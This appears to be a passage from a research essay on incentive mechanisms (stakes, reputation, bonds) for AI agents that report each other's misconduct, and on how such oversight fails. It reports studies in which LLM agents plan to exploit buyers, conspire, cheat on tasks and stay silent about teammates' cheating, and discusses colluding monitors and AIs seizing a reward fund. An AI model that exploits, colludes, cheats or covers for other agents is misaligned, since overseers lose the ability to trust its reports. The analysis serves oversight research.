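Backfire also deters less near the end of a game, because an agent with no rounds left has nothing to lose. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) tested AI sellers in a market where only reputation kept them honest, and found that every seller planned to exploit buyers near the end, though it measured plans rather than actions. Still, reputation is a weak stake for an accuser about to leave the market, whereas a money bond works until the accuser leaves.

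### How escalating penalties treat busy honest accusers

Under EscRepVote, anyone who keeps making mistakes at a steady rate, however low, eventually loses their reputation. This includes an honest accuser that is right 95% of the time.

| Reports filed | False | Reputation, RepVote | Reputation, EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
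| 1,000 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

After 1,000 reports, this accuser has a worse reputation than a newcomer whose only report was wrong. The simulations lasted only 15 rounds, so this problem could hardly have appeared in them. It would be the scheme's main defect for an AI monitor that files thousands of reports a month. In the running example, a report was worth having even if it had only a 20% chance of being right, but an accuser that filed such reports would lose its influence almost at once.

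A designer could count only an accuser's last 100 reports, so that old mistakes expire. The designer could also forgive a small share of errors. Yu's penalty for merchants has a similar tolerance, because some complaints against honest merchants are mistaken. If EscRepVote forgave one false report in 20, the accuser in the table would keep a reputation close to 1. A liar could use the same allowance, but would have to file 19 valid reports for each unpenalized false one.

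### When the accusation itself does the damage

A platform may suspend an accused agent while it investigates. The accuser then gets part of what it wants before anyone rules on the charge. In the running example, the reward is 100, the stake is 25, and the adjudicator upholds 5% of false charges. A fabricated charge earns on average

0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 25 = −18.75.

A false report therefore loses money unless the rival's suspension is worth more than 18.75 to the accuser. If each day of suspension is worth 10, a two-day investigation is enough to make lying profitable.

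A higher stake can offset this, but it must exceed (D + 5)/0.95, where D is what the suspension is worth. The last column of the table shows how sure an honest accuser with no rival must be to gain by reporting at that stake, given that this adjudicator also rejects 30% of true charges.

| Value of the suspension | Stake needed | Confidence an honest accuser needs |
|---|---|---|
| 18.75 | 25 | 23% |
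| 50 | 58 | 49% |
| 100 | 111 | 73% |
| 150 | 163 | 88% |
| 217 | 233 | 100% |

If the suspension is worth more than about 217, any stake large enough to deter a liar also deters an honest accuser with complete proof. Reducing what a liar gains from an unproven charge therefore makes more sense. The platform can do this by investigating faster or by letting the accused keep working until the ruling.

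Sometimes it is too dangerous to wait for an investigation to finish before suspending the accused agent. Suppose that leaving a guilty agent active during the investigation causes 500 units of harm, and suspending an innocent one causes 200. Suspension is then worthwhile if the charge has more than a 29% chance of being true (200/700). A charge with a 25% chance of being true justifies an investigation but not a suspension.

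Suspending accused agents can change these odds by attracting false charges. If 40 of 100 charges are true, the platform should suspend every accused agent. But if this attracts another 100 fabricated charges, only 20% are true, and the platform should suspend none of them. One solution is to let accusers choose between an ordinary charge, which would require a stake of 25 and leave the accused at work, and a request for immediate suspension, which would require a stake of 58 or more. Accusers who are 30% sure could still file an ordinary charge.

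An agent that files a false report can also gain from a wrong ruling. If the adjudicator upholds 5% of false charges and permanently removes the accused, filing one is profitable when the rival's removal is worth more than 375 to the accuser, even without a suspension. Only a more accurate adjudicator, a higher stake or a milder punishment for the accused reduces this incentive.

Large competitors are the hardest to deter because they often gain the most from a rival's suspension. Suppose a suspension is worth 200 to a large seller and 10 to a small one. Deterring the large seller takes a stake of 216, but if everyone had to post that much, an honest small seller would have to be 97% sure before reporting. The platform could instead require 216 from the large seller and 25 from the small one, but the large seller would then have a reason to file its reports through a small account.

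### Coming back under a new name

Under EscRepVote, an accuser with one false report has a reputation of 0.33, while a new account has 0.67. Opening a new account is easier than filing the six valid reports needed to get back to 0.67, so the penalty for a newcomer's first lie is no greater than the effort of opening another account.

Filing a false report can cost an AI agent almost nothing. ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries in which AI agents can register and rate each other. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studied these registries on three blockchains and found widespread manipulation of ratings through fake identities. According to *AgentValve* (2026), the typical network fee for submitting one rating on Ethereum is $0.055, so 1,000 fake ratings would cost about $55.

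A registration fee would make new accounts more expensive. In the running example, if a suspension is worth 50, a liar who stakes 25 on a fabricated charge earns an average profit of 31.25. A fee slightly above that removes the profit if the liar can use each account only once. An honest accuser who files 100 reports from one account pays about 0.31 per report in fees. But if a new account can accuse 15 rivals at once, the fee would have to exceed 469, so the platform should also limit newcomers to one open report at a time.

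*Anduin* (2026) points out that deposits and identity checks easily defeat fake accounts, but that the fees can be too high for AI agents that trade in fractions of a cent. Its rating system relies on records of past payments instead. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends grouping accounts funded by the same source and limiting each group's influence.

The most direct remedy is to tie each agent to a verified person. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes giving each person at most one basic credential and linking all of that person's agents to it. Ten reports from one owner would then count as one. This would also stop accusers from improving their records by setting up accounts to break rules and then reporting them. Six such accounts are enough to make up for a first false report. But accusers who fear retaliation may not want to be identified.

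A good reputation can also become a reason to cheat. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a service provider whose reputation attracts business. The more money customers entrust to it, the more it can steal before starting again under a new name. Suppose it can either steal 60% of the money it handles in a period or earn an honest fee of 5%, and starting again costs 100. Theft then pays more than honesty in that period if the provider handles more than about 182 (100/0.55).

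Gatta and colleagues then add a stake that grows with the amount handled. If the provider has to deposit 40% of that amount, and tying up the money costs it 1% of the deposit, the limit rises to about 650. The deposit makes theft less attractive, but honest providers also bear its cost, and some may respond by putting less effort into their service.

If a platform suspends agents on the word of an accuser with an excellent record, that accuser can report honestly until a lie would be very valuable. Under EscRepVote, an accuser with 30 valid reports can file two false ones and still have a better reputation than a newcomer. The stake should therefore grow with the harm an accusation can do, even for accusers who have always been right.

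### Bonds for reporting a conspiracy

Agents that secretly work together are hard to catch from outside, but each knows about the others. *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) proposes using rewards and bonds to turn them against each other. The scheme is for robots and other agents that share a pool of tasks.

Every agent that joins locks up an honesty deposit. A conspirator who wants to report the others first sends the system's manager an encrypted notice, with a special signature that proves the notice comes from one of the agents without revealing which one. The manager then locks up the reward, and the accuser uses an anonymous address to add a bond equal to the honesty deposit. The accuser names the conspirators and describes their plan only after these steps are complete.

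The manager watches to see whether the accused do what the report predicted. If they do, their deposits go to the accuser, which also gets its bond back. If they don't, the accuser loses its bond. The accused keep working in the meantime, so a false accuser can't profit by getting them suspended.

Liu and colleagues consider several attacks on the scheme. Conspirators could demand money from each other as a guarantee of silence, or try to identify whoever reported them. Anonymity is the defense against both. An agent could also profit from a conspiracy before reporting it, so reports earn nothing once the damage has begun. The bond is supposed to prevent agents from inventing a conspiracy to collect the reward.

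Liu and colleagues say that a sufficiently large bond makes invented charges unprofitable, but their own formulas contradict this. Let D be the deposit and n the number of supposed conspirators, including the accuser. If the manager believes the charge with probability q, the accuser's expected gain is

q(n − 1)D − (1 − q)D = (qn − 1)D.

The gain is positive whenever q is above 1/n, whatever the size of the bond, because the reward grows in proportion to it. Naming more agents also helps the liar, as long as the story remains believable. A charge against one agent is profitable only if it succeeds more than half the time, but a charge against nine is profitable if it succeeds more than 10% of the time. Multiplying the bond by the number of agents accused would keep the threshold at one half.

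The deposit matters more for whether conspirators report each other. Liu and colleagues calculate that it should be at least half of the total profit from all tasks, because two conspirators might divide everything between them. In their simulation, agents competed for 1,000 tasks that paid 100 each. If costs took up half of each payment, the deposit should have been at least 25,000, but it was only 1,000. The mathematical guarantee therefore didn't apply unless costs took up nearly all of each payment.

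Without conspiracies, the ten simulated agents completed 70.5% of the tasks. This fell to 62.3% when two of them conspired to block the others, and returned to 70.5% when one conspirator reported the plan. In other runs, two agents filed false reports alongside the true one. The manager rejected all the false reports, and a liar lost exactly one bond, ending up with about 6,000 instead of 7,000. These runs show what happens if the manager always judges reports correctly, but whether it would do so is the main uncertainty.

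Three language models also decided whether to conspire. Without a deposit, they always did. When the models were set to answer as predictably as possible, a deposit of 1,000 stopped Gemini altogether, and one of 2,000 stopped DeepSeek. With a deposit of 1,000, removing anonymity raised DeepSeek's rate of conspiring from 63% to 85%. Liu and colleagues argue that without the accuser's bond, the scheme would invite endless false reports, but they didn't test this.

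Another test of the scheme used two robot arms and a small robot car. Without rewards for reporting, one arm offered the car a share of the profit to block the other arm, and the car held an auction between the two arms. With rewards, the robots said they would not conspire.

The scheme depends on an honest manager, because the smart contract guarantees that the money follows the manager's verdict but not that the verdict is right. Liu and colleagues defend this assumption by saying that a dishonest manager could sabotage the system anyway, but a manager with no wish to sabotage anything could still be biased toward rejecting reports. It keeps the bond whenever it rejects a report and only breaks even when it accepts one, since the conspirators' deposits cover the reward.

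Anonymity also makes it harder to use reputation as a stake. The manager can tell when the same key has signed two reports, and rejects the second. This limits each liar to one invented charge per key, but it also stops an honest agent from reporting a second conspiracy with the same key. The manager could instead use the repeated signatures to keep a record for each anonymous accuser.

### Whether AI systems can police each other

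Some critics think no system of rewards and penalties will make AI systems reliable overseers of each other. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the idea to a few children who govern a city of sociopaths. The children can use their treasure chest to reward anyone who reveals a plot, but this works only until the sociopaths can take the chest.

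Liu's numbers show how this could happen. If ten conspirators have each deposited 1,000, one who reports the others gains 9,000. Stealing all the deposits would get each conspirator only 1,000, so reporting would still be better. But if they had a 20% chance of seizing something worth 1 million, each could expect 20,000 from staying loyal. If the prize were control over everything, including the reward fund, no deposit they could afford would make reporting the better choice.

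The supplement also argues that every additional AI adds ways to fail. A monitor may be too weak to understand the tricks of the system it watches, or capable enough to betray its owners itself. If nobody can get one AI to do good work, adding more is unlikely to help. Catching an AI that cheats also does little good if its owners don't know what to do next.

Ye and Steinhardt's results partly support this. Their first scheme gave bad agents a new way to attack, and in some settings it did worse than removing agents at random. But better rules for handling reports helped, even though half the agents were bad. These agents competed with each other and seldom tried to coordinate, and none of them tried to fool the model that checked the reports. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about capable systems with a common goal. Liu and colleagues assume that each agent cares only about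 its own profit, which rules out a common goal.

Collusion by small groups may be manageable when violations are easy to prove. *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018) extends the token scheme for monitors described earlier and proves that no group up to a chosen size can gain by colluding. The proof assumes that anyone can confirm a violation in almost no time, so it doesn't cover disputes such as whether an ad is misleading.

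AI systems can also fail as overseers without conspiring. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) gave teams of AI agents programming tasks that nobody could complete honestly. In a third of the teams, a scripted teammate announced that it had cheated. Two Claude models mentioned the cheating in 87% to 97% of their final reports, while five models from other companies did so in 0% to 20%. Telling agents that a human auditor would read the team's chat made little difference: 31% of those told reported the cheater, compared with 29% of those not told.

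The models that usually reported the cheater were the ones that never cheated themselves. Most of the others cheated often, though one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, couldn't have reported the cheating because it never read the teammate's message. Agents also influenced each other. DeepSeek's model cheated 78% of the time when the teammate said nothing, 98% when the teammate admitted cheating, and 45% when the teammate said it had reported the problem honestly. Adding an agent can therefore make a team better or worse. Ozer and colleagues offered no reward for reporting and set no penalty for false reports, so we don't know whether a reward would have led the models that stayed silent to report the cheating.

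A penalty for false alarms can't fix this kind of silence, and it gives overseers who have agreed to protect each other another reason to say nothing. Planting violations could expose these overseers, as it does a silent code critic.
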